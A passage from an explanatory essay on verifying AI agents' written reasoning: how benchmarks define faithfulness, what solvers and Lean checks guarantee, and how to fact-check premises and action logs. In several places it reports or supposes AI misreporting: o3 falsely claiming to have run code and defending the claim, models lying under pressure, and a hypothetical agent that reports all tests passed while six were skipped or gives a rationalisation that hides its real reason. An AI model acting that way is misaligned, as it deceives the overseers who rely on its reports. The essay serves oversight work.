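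Lee and Hockenmaier then record both uses of "faithfulness". The more common one is logical consistency with the query and earlier steps, which combines groundedness with validity. The other is accurate representation of the model's internal reasoning. They place this second use under coherence because, they argue, an answer is unfaithful if the earlier steps do not support it. But it does not fit well there. The lawyer's argument supports his conclusion throughout, so a check for coherence would pass it and miss the cards.

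### Three benchmarks and what they measure

Three papers from 2026 show how far the definitions have drifted. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) test whether language models can judge other models' reasoning. They divide faithfulness into causality (whether each step logically follows from the steps before it) and coverage (whether the essential intermediate inferences are present). Despite its name, their causality criterion is a test of validity. They acknowledge that another benchmark uses "faithfulness" to mean agreement with a model's internal computation.

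Researchers took 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had approved every step. In each, they replaced one step near the middle with a plausible but illogical version written by a language model. A judge model then saw the earlier steps and the altered one, and had to say whether the altered step followed from the earlier ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% of the altered steps, o4-mini 92.0% and GPT-4.1 82.7%. DeepSeek-V3.1 also rejected 29.6% of the original, correct steps, against 10.4% for o4-mini, so its lead came partly from rejecting more steps overall, including correct ones.

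These figures measure how well a judge can spot a bad inference, but not whether it can spot a rationalisation, because the altered solutions don't record how any model reached an answer. Someone who reads "94.7% detection of causal unfaithfulness" as the chance of catching an agent that hides its real reasons mistakes a validity score for a faithfulness score.

To test coverage, Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. Even with 70% gone, the average ratings stayed around 3. The judges seem to have treated smooth text as complete, letting plausibility affect their ratings.

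The second paper, *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), uses more of the language of causal inference. It defines "intra-chain faithfulness" as a measure of a chain's quality that covers the logical dependencies between its steps and the correctness of their content. In logical terms, this combines validity with premise truth.

To compute the score, they cut a chain of thought at some point and have a model write a second continuation from the same beginning, with a deliberate error. In one example, a right triangle has a side of 7 opposite an angle whose sine is 0.7. The original continuation calculates the hypotenuse, 10, and then uses Pythagoras' theorem to get √51 for the remaining side. The altered one gives the hypotenuse, 10, as the remaining side. A language model then chooses between the two continuations. The faithfulness score *F* is the proportion of comparisons, across different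 cuts and kinds of error, in which it chooses the original.

A second score, *C*, estimates the model's confidence that the chain leads to the correct answer, and the overall rating is *F* × *C*. If the model prefers the original in 6 of 8 comparisons (*F* = 0.75) and *C* is 0.8, the rating is 0.6.

Sun and colleagues measure how their intervention affects the preference of the model acting as evaluator. They do not test whether the original chain caused the original answer. The comparison is sensible because models tend to favor their own writing and both continuations here come from a model. It can help to select better arguments, but a high score is possible even if the model had determined its answer, √51, before it wrote the chain.

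*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) is the clearest of the three about what it leaves out. It covers context faithfulness and excludes process faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning reflects the model's own decision process. A step is context-faithful if every claim in it is either directly supported by the supplied documents or validly deduced from them. The label therefore covers both groundedness and validity.

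Context-faithfulness does not depend on whether the premises are true. Under this scheme, a model that brings in outside knowledge commits a grounding error, even if that knowledge is true. An agent that repeats a mistake in the developer's summary is therefore context-faithful, and one that corrects the mistake from its own knowledge is not.

Their list of errors does separate the two components. One group contains errors of inference, such as treating a sufficient condition as necessary, which is the agent's mistake when it leaves out "only". The other contains errors in handling the evidence, such as contradicting a document or attaching a fact to the wrong person. Readers can use these categories to recover much of the information that the single label "unfaithful" leaves out.

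### Reading a faithfulness score

The table translates the labels into the terms of logic and causation.

| Label | What it asks | Nearest equivalent | Can a sound rationalisation pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness (Lee and Hockenmaier) | Is the step true according to the query? | Groundedness | Yes, if the query supports its premises |
| Validity (Lee and Hockenmaier) | Is the step free of errors? | Validity, with some premise truth | Yes |
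| Coherence (Lee and Hockenmaier) | Do earlier steps supply what this one needs? | Completeness of the written argument | Yes |
| Utility (Lee and Hockenmaier) | Does the step help to reach the correct answer? | None | Yes |
| Causality (Mittal and Arike) | Does the step follow from earlier ones? | Validity | Yes |
| Coverage (Mittal and Arike) | Are the essential inferences present? | Completeness of the written argument | Yes, if it leaves out no essential inference |
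| Intra-chain faithfulness (Sun and colleagues) | Do the steps depend on one another logically, with correct content? | Validity and premise truth, as a language model judges them | Yes |
| Context faithfulness (Pham and colleagues) | Do the documents support or entail every claim? | Groundedness and validity | Yes, if the documents support its premises |
| Process faithfulness (Pham and colleagues) | Does the text reflect the model's decision process? | Faithfulness | No |

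Even the measures that examine only the text are not interchangeable. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results for evaluators that had judged two of the four criteria. Skill at judging groundedness was only weakly related to skill at judging validity in REVEAL, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning. Skill at judging validity was closely related to skill at judging coherence. None of their comparisons tested what caused an answer, so they give no reason to expect that an evaluator that does well on any of the four criteria could recognise a rationalisation.

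Pham and colleagues report a figure that is easy to misread when quoted out of context. In their test set, 49.5% of the reasoning chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. "Unfaithful" here means that the documents don't support or entail the step, so the figure doesn't show that models often conceal how they reached correct answers. Such a step may accurately report a bad inference. The figure also doesn't indicate how often this happens in everyday use, because the test set consists of chains on which automatic judges had disagreed.

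Suppose a vendor tells the company in the running example that its agent's reasoning is "96% faithful". If the vendor measured context faithfulness, then 96% of the agent's steps keep to the update's documents or follow from them. That figure is useful if the company is worried about invented file names. But the company can't tell from it whether a note from the lead engineer sways approvals, because none of the vendor's tests added or removed such a note.

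The choice of measure matters even more when a developer trains a model to improve its score. Pham and colleagues report that adding a signal for context faithfulness to training improved both accuracy and the reliability of the reasoning, as they define it. An agent trained this way might learn to reason from the documents, or it might learn to write better-supported arguments for decisions it still makes on other grounds. Its context faithfulness score would rise in both cases.

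## How can one check that the conclusion follows from the premises?

A reviewer can show that an argument is invalid by finding one possible case in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. If the word "only" is removed from the update-reviewing agent's argument, one such case is a logging update that alters user accounts through the logging module's own access to them.

Showing that an argument is valid is harder, because the reviewer has to rule out every such case, including those nobody has thought of. A computer can do this for many arguments written in a formal language. A program called a solver looks for a way to make the premises and the denial of the conclusion all true at once. If there is one, it is a counterexample. If the solver proves that there is none, the argument is valid. With "only" put back, the agent's argument passes this test.

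But AI systems usually give their reasons in ordinary language, so the reasons have to be translated into a formal language first, and most of the difficulty is in that translation.

### From English to logic

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks a chain of thought automatically, one step at a time. A language model translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations. A solver, Z3, then compares the translation with the statements VeriCoT has already accepted.

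If those statements contradict the step, VeriCoT records a contradiction. If they entail it, meaning that the step must be true if they are, VeriCoT accepts it. If they do neither, the language model looks for a premise that would make the step follow, either in the question and documents or in common sense. VeriCoT labels the step "ungrounded" if it finds none, and "untranslatable" if the model cannot express the step in the available logic.

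Any added premise must also be consistent with the accepted statements. Otherwise, any step would pass the test, because contradictory premises entail every statement.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a benefit claim. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and a document states that a child qualifies for benefits if they are under 21 and live with their parent. The question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023. The chain of thought has four steps:

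1. "Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob." VeriCoT has accepted nothing yet, so nothing entails this. The model finds the same information in the question and adds it as a premise.
2. "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023." This does not follow from the birth year alone, because the solver has no information about how ages relate to birth years. The model adds a common-sense premise, age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x), which means that a person's age in a given year is at most that year minus their birth year. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows.
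3. "A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies." The model adds the document's rule about children under 21. Anyone aged 18 or younger is under 21, so the rule entails the step.
4. "Therefore, Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023." This follows from the accepted statements without a new premise.

Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction if the second step had put Charlie at "at most 15". By their own definitions, the step would instead be ungrounded, unless the model found another premise to support it. The added premise gives only an upper limit of 18, and a boy of 14 satisfies both limits. A contradiction would also need a lower limit, such as the premise that a person's age is at least the difference in years minus one. It is easy to read one's knowledge of the world into a formula, even after writing the formula oneself.

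### What a pass or a failure means

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on three sets of questions: ProofWriter, which uses small invented collections of facts and rules; BioASQ, which pairs biomedical questions with research abstracts; and LegalBench-SARA, which covers American tax law. They ran it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a 2024 model several generations behind current ones, so a newer model might well translate more steps correctly. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

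| Dataset | Chains that passed | Correct answers among all chains | Correct answers among passed chains | Correct answers among failed chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 60.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80.5% |
| LegalBench-SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 78.8% |

The VeriCoT paper describes passing its check as a strong predictor of a correct answer. That is true of ProofWriter, but much less clear for BioASQ, where reasoning chains that failed were almost as likely to have correct answers as chains that passed. Only about 86 of the 340 BioASQ chains passed, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A correct answer is also only indirect evidence that VeriCoT classified the argument correctly, since a bad argument can lead to a right answer.

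Most chains failed, but often because VeriCoT could not verify them rather than because they were invalid. In a tax question about a farm worker, one step included the claim that "there might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT could not translate a claim about what might be the case, so the chain failed. The argument did not need this step, and the chain passed once the model removed it.

In one ProofWriter puzzle, the mouse eats the tiger, and three rules lead from there to the conclusion that the mouse visits the rabbit. The chain of thought applied the rules correctly but added that "no other eating relationships exist". VeriCoT labelled this step ungrounded, although the conclusion doesn't depend on the addition. As VeriCoT translated it, the addition is false, because the puzzle also states that the rabbit eats the dog. The solver did not report a contradiction because it compares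 each step only with the statements accepted so far, which did not include the fact about the rabbit.

VeriCoT looks for premises that would support a step, but finding them does not show that they are true. When Feng and colleagues switched off this search, the pass rates fell to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. Nearly all the passes therefore depended on premises that VeriCoT supplied, though many of these restate facts from the question. The solver would even accept the premise "if the earlier steps are true, so is this one", and a premise of that kind can make any argument valid.

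To catch bad premises, Feng and colleagues had a language model judge them separately. Depending on the dataset, the model judged that the supplied text supported 87.3% to 96.4% of the premises drawn from it. It accepted between 83.9% (for tax law) and 93.0% of the common-sense premises, but rated only 77.0% to 81.1% of them as necessary. If the judgements were independent, a tax-law argument with four common-sense premises would have about an even chance of including at least one that the model rejects.

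An added premise can also produce a contradiction. One BioASQ question asked whether connexin hemichannels, a type of pore in cell membranes, could deliver drugs. The chain stated that only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons can pass through these pores, then concluded that large therapeutic molecules can pass through. The model added the premise that all large therapeutic molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and the solver found a contradiction. This looks like a real flaw that a reader could miss, but a reviewer has to confirm that the added premise is true before concluding that the chain is at fault.

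Feng and colleagues also sent VeriCoT's findings back to the model so that it could revise its reasoning. Pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but answer accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on each dataset. The revisions mostly made the arguments easier to check. A reviewer may prefer the revised argument, but it may be a less accurate account of how the model first reached its answer.

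### Bad translations and unsupported steps

When a step fails, the fault may lie in the argument or in the translation. In *SymDiag*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to tell the two apart by translating every chain twice. One translation follows the text directly. For the other, the language model first restates each step more strictly, to expose assumptions that the original wording may hide. If the two translations give a step different meanings, or if the failure disappears after a harmless change such as renaming a variable, they attribute the failure to translation.

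If the failure remains, SymDiag returns evidence that a person can check, such as a counterexample or a missing premise. For the agent's argument without "only", a counterexample would be an update that changes user accounts without changing the database module. A developer can find out whether the company's software allows this without knowing any logic.

The separation matters in practice because more than half of the errors in SymDiag's first checks came from faulty translations or programs that did not run. Repeated corrections removed most of these faults and raised the pass rate from 53.4% to 81.4%. Even when the two translations agree, both may be wrong, because the same model writes them and may mistranslate a sentence in the same way both times.

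Cui and colleagues tested SymDiag on 240 chains that people had checked. It scored 70.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It did better than the alternatives they tried, including language-model judges, but it still made many mistakes. They call a chain "faithful" if its answer is correct and it has no verifiable defect, so their score does not measure whether the written reasons caused the answer.

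*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the translation problem by restricting what the model can write. A model solving a logic puzzle makes one claim at a time in a fixed format, such as "Alice, pet, Cat", and a program checks each claim before the model continues. In one of the paper's examples of ordinary reasoning, the model correctly concluded that Adam was the engineer but listed him as the teacher in its final answer. A program that keeps track of accepted claims would catch this error.

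SymStep checks only that a new claim is consistent with the claims already accepted, not that it follows from the clues. Once the program has accepted that Bob lives in the blue house, it will also accept that Carol lives in the green one, even if the clues don't settle where she lives. The model then receives the message "Correct deduction accepted", although the program has checked only consistency. VeriCoT would call such a step ungrounded.

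With SymStep, Claude Haiku solved 12 of 14 puzzles, compared with none using an ordinary chain of thought. It solved all 14 when the program also pointed out which unanswered question had the fewest remaining options. In a smaller test on six puzzles, the model solved every puzzle in three runs when given only these hints, while its success rate was 72% when given only error reports. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the hints, and little from catching bad steps.

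The results are uncertain because the samples are very small and some scores may be wrong. Usmanova and colleagues attribute some scores of zero for another model, Claude Sonnet, to a program that failed to read its answers properly, and Haiku's zeros may need rechecking too. The fixed format can also lower accuracy on tasks it suits badly. On 35 algebra problems, Haiku answered 66% correctly with SymStep and no hints, compared with 89% using an ordinary chain of thought.

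### What a checked proof guarantees

Mathematicians can get a stronger guarantee from a proof assistant such as Lean. Lean combines a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs with a program that checks them. The proof must give every step, or instructions from which Lean can construct it. A small program called the kernel then checks the completed proof against fixed rules. If the kernel accepts it, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms, so a reader doesn't have to trust the author or understand the proof.

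Lean lets an author declare extra axioms or use a placeholder to leave a gap in a proof. A careful reader can detect these loopholes by having Lean list any extra axioms or placeholders the theorem depends on.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. For example, its subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so it will accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. A reader who reads the minus sign in the usual sense will misunderstand what the proof shows.

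The same thing can happen with a claim about safety. Suppose the company in the running example translates "this update cannot alter user data" as "this update never writes to the accounts table". A proof of the formal statement could be correct even if the update overwrites the backups the company uses to restore its accounts. Someone who knows what the company means by "user data" has to read the formal statement to catch the omission.

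### The October 2026 manuscripts

Only part of the AI-written mathematics that OpenAI published in October 2026 has been formalised in Lean. OpenAI had released ten earlier results in August, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model that found the arguments later formalised all ten. For the October release, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

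OpenAI published the manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. These 17 are a little over 2% of the release, but this figure doesn't estimate the error rate, because nobody could have examined all 722 manuscripts in a day.

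Lean should catch a mistake such as a wrong sign, if the formal proof follows the written one. Without Lean, experts have to check the proof, and each subject has few of them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results OpenAI published to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean verification. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant, and that only one had a Lean verification.

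A Lean proof may not match the written argument that people read. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for the motion of fluids. According to Mint, its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two different proofs.

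If Hansen is right, the result is probably correct. But the kernel has not checked the argument in the paper, which a mathematician would study to learn why the result is true. That argument could contain an invalid step that the Lean proof would not reveal.

A dispute over Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is instead about the statement being proved. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, and described this as part of another famous prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit argues that the Lean code establishes only a weak form of existence. He points out that the official description of the problem excludes this form unless further work establishes certain properties of the theory. If he is right, the announcement claimed too much, even if every line of the Lean code is correct.

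Woit offers one hostile reading, and settling the matter takes someone who understands both the physics and the formal definitions. That person has much less to read than a traditional referee would, because a reader who trusts the kernel can skip the 1,147 pages of OpenAI's written proof and concentrate on what the theorem states.

### Judges and scores

Most reasoning by AI systems is never checked with a solver or a proof assistant. The usual alternative is to have another language model judge whether each step follows. Such a judge needs no translation into formal language and can assess almost any text, including the remark about jurisdiction that VeriCoT could not handle, but its opinion does not guarantee that a step follows. Cui and colleagues warn that judges may prefer fluent reasoning to sound reasoning, and a proposed answer can also mislead them. Usmanova and colleagues point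 out that a model that checks its own steps may repeat its mistakes.

False alarms are a practical problem even with a judge that finds most errors. Suppose a reviewer uses DeepSeek-V3.1 to check 1,000 steps, of which 50 are invalid. At the rates Mittal and Arike measured, it would flag about 47 of the invalid steps and 281 of the valid ones, so about one warning in seven would be correct. With o4-mini's rates, about one in three would be.

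Process reward models give each step a numerical score instead of a written opinion. Developers train them on examples of good and bad steps and use the scores to choose among several attempts at a problem or to train other models. A reviewer can't tell from a low score whether the step fails to follow, rests on a false premise or is merely unusual. Some developers now use formal verification to label the training examples, which ties the scores more closely to validity, but the score for a new step is still an estimate.

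One can reasonably combine these methods by having a judge check every step and flag the doubtful ones, then having a solver test those that translate well into a formal language. Where the two disagree, the solver's counterexample is more useful than the judge's opinion, because a person can check whether the case it describes is possible.

### Arguments that resist formalisation

VeriCoT's pass rate on invented rules was about three times its rate on tax law, and some ordinary arguments fit formal logic even less well than tax law does. For example, a solver would reject the inductive argument that a logging update is harmless because the last 400 were, but a reviewer would still not know how strong that evidence is.

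If each logging update had a 0.75% chance of altering user data, a run of 400 harmless ones would occur only about 5% of the time. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower. That may be enough to justify releasing a single update that the company can easily reverse. But if the company releases 1,000 such updates a year, the same record is compatible with about seven of them altering user data.

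The calculation assumes that the company would have noticed any harm and that the updates are alike. An update that gave the logging module new write access would be unlike the others.

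## How can one check that the premises are true?

To check a premise, a reviewer has to compare it with something outside the justification, and the right comparison depends on the kind of premise. Suppose the agent that reviews software updates writes:

> The developer's summary lists 14 changed files. Twelve belong to the logging module and two are documentation, so the update changes no other code. Documentation cannot alter user data. I ran the test suite and all tests passed.

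This short text contains four kinds of premise.

| Kind of premise | Example | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement from a supplied document | "The summary lists 14 changed files" | Compare it with the document | Errors in the document |
| General fact | "Documentation cannot alter user data" | Find independent evidence | Evidence the search does not find |
| Result of an earlier step | "The update changes no other code" | Recompute it from the original data | Errors in the data |
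| Report of an action or observation | "All tests passed" | Compare it with the execution log | Anything the log does not record |

### When the document is wrong

Comparing a premise with a supplied document shows whether the premise is grounded in that document, but not whether it is true. Suppose an AI agent wants to delete a table of old orders, and the company's operations manual says backups are kept for 30 days. The agent writes: "The company keeps backups for 30 days, so an engineer could still restore this table two weeks from now." The premise matches the manual, but it is false because an engineer cut the period to seven days last month and nobody updated the manual.

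A checker that has only the manual will pass this premise and reject the correct figure of seven days.

If the agent wrote "the manual gives 30 days" instead, its premise would be true, but the reviewer would still have to check the backup system's settings to find out whether the backup will exist in two weeks.

### Looking for evidence

A general fact may have no supplied document to support it, so the checker has to search for evidence. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, a benchmark for testing automatic checkers of this kind. The benchmark contains 1,002 chains of thought, with 3,360 steps in total, that three language models wrote in answer to 704 questions.

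Annotators first sorted the steps into those that state a fact that needs checking against an outside source, those that draw an inference from earlier steps, and those that do both. For each factual step, a search program retrieved up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia, and annotators judged whether these fully supported the step, partly supported it, contradicted it or did none of these. For each inference, they judged whether it followed, assuming every stated fact was true.

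Annotators checked the premises and the inference separately because each task can interfere with the other. In one example, an answer gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference counts as correct.

The retrieved paragraphs fully supported only 43.8% of the factual steps, but 87.5% of the inferences were correct. About 77% of the answers had at least one factual step without full support, while 18.5% had at least one incorrect inference.

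These figures overstate how often the models got their facts wrong. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps and found that 21 were true. For 13 of these, the search had found a relevant paragraph, but confirming the step required further knowledge, such as what the abbreviation ACM stands for. For another six, the search had returned irrelevant paragraphs. Some questions also required estimates that one can rarely check against Wikipedia, such as how much water a school uses in a week.

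A reviewer should therefore treat "unsupported" as "unchecked" and distinguish it from "contradicted". For example, an ordinary search would probably find nothing against the agent's premise about documentation, but the premise is false for a project that runs the code examples in its documentation against a live database.

### Recomputing earlier results

A premise that comes from an earlier step needs to be recomputed from the original data. A script can count the files in the update and find which modules they belong to. If it counts the files listed in the developer's summary instead, it will miss any that the summary omits.

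One wrong result can also affect everything after it. Once a chain contains a bad inference, REVEAL leaves the correctness of later inferences undefined. A reviewer can instead correct the result and continue from there to see whether the mistake changes the conclusion.

### Can one checker do both jobs?

Using one program to check both facts and inferences would be convenient. The table shows how well five checkers did each job on REVEAL. The entailment model is a fairly small model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and the other four are general language models used as judges. Each score, from 0 to 100, is the average of the F1 scores for good and bad steps, so a checker gains little by approving everything.

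| Checker | Is the step supported by the evidence? | Does the step follow from earlier ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| PaLM 2-L | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2 | 65.2 | 59.4 |

The entailment model was the best at judging support and the worst at judging inferences, where it scored 12 points below the weakest language-model judge. Tossing a coin for each inference would have scored about 45. The entailment model's score fell from 88.4 to 55.0 when it had to distinguish contradiction from lack of support.

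Lee and Hockenmaier found a weak relationship between the two skills in these results, and they warn against using one model for both jobs. However, the evidence for a weak correlation is thin. The correlation calculated from the table is about 0.08, where 1 would be perfect, but it rises to about 0.67 without the entailment model. The second figure comes from four judges that are now several generations old.

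Pham and colleagues tested how well newer judges find grounding errors and inference errors. Judges that were good at finding one kind were usually good at finding the other, largely because stronger models did better at both. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model trained on the benchmark's own examples, scored about 77 on grounding and only 55 on inference. The larger Gemma 4 31B, without that training, scored about 77 on grounding and 78 on inference. Testing only grounding would make the two models look equally good.

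The two sets of results are compatible. A strong general model may well do both jobs, but a good score on one is weak evidence of ability at the other, especially if the checker is small or has special training. A company therefore needs to measure performance on both jobs before it relies on a single checker.

It also helps to ask the checker separate questions. When GPT-3 gave a single verdict on each whole answer in REVEAL, it scored 35.6. When Jacovi and colleagues combined its separate decisions about relevance, support and inference at each step, the score rose to 71.9. PaLM 2-L improved from 61.9 to 76.4. The second method also had the checker look at one step at a time, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating facts from inferences.

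### Premise errors in legal reasoning

Most wrong answers in a study of legal reasoning included an error before the conclusion. Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, gave models 175 multiple-choice questions on American civil procedure, each with the relevant rules. People then labelled four models' answers to 30 of the questions. The strongest of the four was GPT-4-turbo. These 120 answers contained 537 steps before their conclusions.

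About 75% of these steps had no error. The others received 131 error labels. Of these, 115 were for misinterpretation, which includes misreading the law, misapplying it or leaving out part of the supplied context. Eight were for invented facts and eight for irrelevant premises.

The published counts classify 118 of the conclusions:

| Conclusion | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with no error | 35 | 30% |
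| Right, with a false premise | 9 | 8% |
| Wrong, with a false premise | 59 | 50% |
| Wrong, with incomplete premises | 11 | 9% |
| Other errors | 4 | 3% |

The study counts every step before the last as a premise, so these numbers don't give the ratio of false premises to invalid inferences. If a model misapplies a rule in its third step, this counts as a premise error, but a logician would call it a bad inference whose result later serves as a premise. The study's "soundness score" is the share of these premises without errors, and doesn't measure whether the conclusion follows.

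The labels show how little one can find by comparing premises with the supplied text. An invented fact conflicts with the text, so any careful reader can spot it. Mishra and colleagues note that to spot a misinterpretation, the reader also needs the expert's answer. In one question, Marla is taking a two-year course in Denver and has no settled plans for afterwards. Many models concluded that she was still legally domiciled in Montana because the course lasts only two years. Their facts were right, but domicile depends on whether she intends to stay in Denver indefinitely, and her open-ended plans count as such an intention.

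The researchers built an automatic judge from GPT-4o to label all 175 questions. The judge found 115 of the 132 steps that people had labelled faulty, but also flagged 44 of the 405 they had labelled good. In Marla's case, it marked "Marla's intent is somewhat ambiguous" as a misinterpretation, although the paper calls her plans ambiguous.

These false alarms matter when a judge checks every step of an answer. According to the judge, GPT-4-turbo chose the right option 72.5% of the time but gave an error-free answer only 41.7% of the time. The people who labelled its answers to 30 questions found a much smaller gap, with the right option in 60% of the answers and no errors in 50%. The judge flagged 16 of GPT-4-turbo's 120 good steps. At that rate, an error-free answer with five steps has about an even chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent.

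The choice of judge can matter even more. On answers from Mistral 7B, the smallest model tested, GPT-4o labelled 86% of the good steps as good, while Gemini 1.5 Flash, given the same instructions, labelled only 21% of them as good.

### A false premise that leads to the right answer

A model can also bring in a premise from a similar problem it has seen before. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested this by turning 25 classic puzzles into 149 variants with different answers. One variant resembles an old riddle in which a dog crosses a river without getting wet because the river is frozen. In the new version, it is a hot, rainy day, and not one bit of the dog's fur gets wet. In a multiple-choice form of the question, the model must choose whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The frozen river is a poor premise here because the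 day is hot, although it is correct in the old riddle.

The study classifies each step in 50 answers, ten from each of five open models, by whether its premise and conclusion are correct. Between 46% and 51% of each model's steps were sound, and another 17% to 19% only restated something. Roughly 25% to 35% reached a wrong conclusion, from either correct or incorrect premises.

Less than 6% of steps fell into the remaining category, "fortuitous correctness", in which a flawed premise happens to lead to a correct conclusion. The update-reviewing agent would make such a step if it wrote "the update changes 12 files, all harmless" when the update changes 14 files, all harmless. An evaluation that checks only the conclusion would miss the error, and the same miscounting could leave out a dangerous file in another update.

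The exact share is uncertain because the sample is small and the study's automatic labels matched human labels only 71% of the time, which is too low to measure such a rare category reliably.

A premise that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues label as flawed can still be correct. The most common premise-level flaw in their study is "insufficient evidence", which accounts for 24% to 27% of these flaws. They define a premise with this flaw as one that is correct but doesn't give enough support to the conclusion, so a fact-checker should pass it.

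### An agent's reports of its own actions

Readers cannot use documents or encyclopedias to confirm that an AI agent ran the tests it says it ran. In April 2025, the AI research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3 often claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. The model had no tool for running code in these conversations but claimed to have run some, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. It also defended such claims when users questioned them.

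A list of the model's tools was enough to refute those claims. An agent that really can run tests is harder to check, because its report may be false even if the log shows a test run. Suppose the log contains these entries:

- 14:02: the agent runs the test suite; 206 tests pass and six are skipped.
- 14:10: the agent edits a logging file.
- 14:15: the agent reports that all tests passed.

The report is wrong about the six skipped tests, and nobody has tested the version that will go live. A reviewer who searches the log only for the word "passed" would miss both problems. The reviewer has to match the claim to a particular run, then check which version of the code that run tested, how many tests ran and what happened to each. The number of tests matters because, in elementary logic, "all tests passed" is true even if there were no tests.

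The log also has to come from the program that carries out the agent's commands, and the agent must not be able to edit it. Otherwise, the log is only the agent's own report. A groundedness checker that treats the whole conversation as evidence can also mistake the agent's reports for proof. If the agent has falsely written "the tests passed", a later step that repeats the claim will look well supported.

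Logs can only partly confirm some reports. If an agent writes "I read the permissions file and saw nothing unusual", the log can show that it opened the file, but not whether it took account of the relevant line, because that depends on the agent's internal processing.

To measure how often an agent makes false reports, a company can list every action the agent claims to have taken, look for each one in the log, and count those that are missing or recorded differently. The rate depends heavily on whether the company counts claims or tasks. If an agent claims ten actions in each of 100 tasks and two claims are false, in different tasks, then 0.2% of its claims are false but 2% of its tasks contain a false report. Someone who has to approve or reject whole tasks needs the second figure.

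### Sincere mistakes

A false premise may be an honest mistake rather than a lie. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Anthropic researchers Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as generating statements the model believes to be false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) likewise measures honesty separately from accuracy. It found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and that many leading models lied under pressure.

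The agent that trusted the outdated manual was sincere when it wrote "30 days". If it had read the seven-day setting and written "30 days" anyway, it would have been lying. A fact-checker would find the premise false in both cases.

Like the agent that trusted the developer's incomplete summary, this agent may have relied on its false premise. But an agent can sincerely believe a premise and still give an unfaithful justification. This one might accept the 30-day figure and still delete the table only because a manager asked for more storage space.

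The difference affects what the company should do next. If the agent relied on the manual, correcting the manual should change its next decision. If it was going to delete the table anyway, it may find another reason.

### Facts that the justification leaves out

A checker that reads only the stated premises cannot notice a missing one. Suppose an agent writes "206 tests passed, so this update is probably safe". The premise is true, as the log shows. But the agent doesn't mention that six other tests were skipped, and those were the only ones that covered user accounts.

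An omission like this can't make the conclusion of a sound argument false, but it can seriously weaken a non-deductive argument like this one. The 206 passes are some evidence that the update is safe, but they provide almost no evidence about user accounts once the reviewer knows which tests the agent skipped. This is true whether the agent selected the favourable evidence or overlooked the rest.

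Automatic judges also have trouble with missing premises. The GPT-4o judge in Mishra and colleagues' study could not distinguish a correct conclusion with incomplete premises from one with adequate premises. VeriCoT's separate judge assesses the premises that the system adds to an argument, a task that does not require looking for facts that count against the conclusion.

A reviewer can find some omissions by listing what matters before reading the justification. For a software update, the list might include every changed file, every permission those files have and every test that did not run. The reviewer then looks up each item in the code and the logs, whether or not the agent mentions it.

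## How can one check that the stated reasons caused the output?

To find out whether the stated reasons caused an output, one has to either change something and see whether the output changes or trace the computation inside the model.

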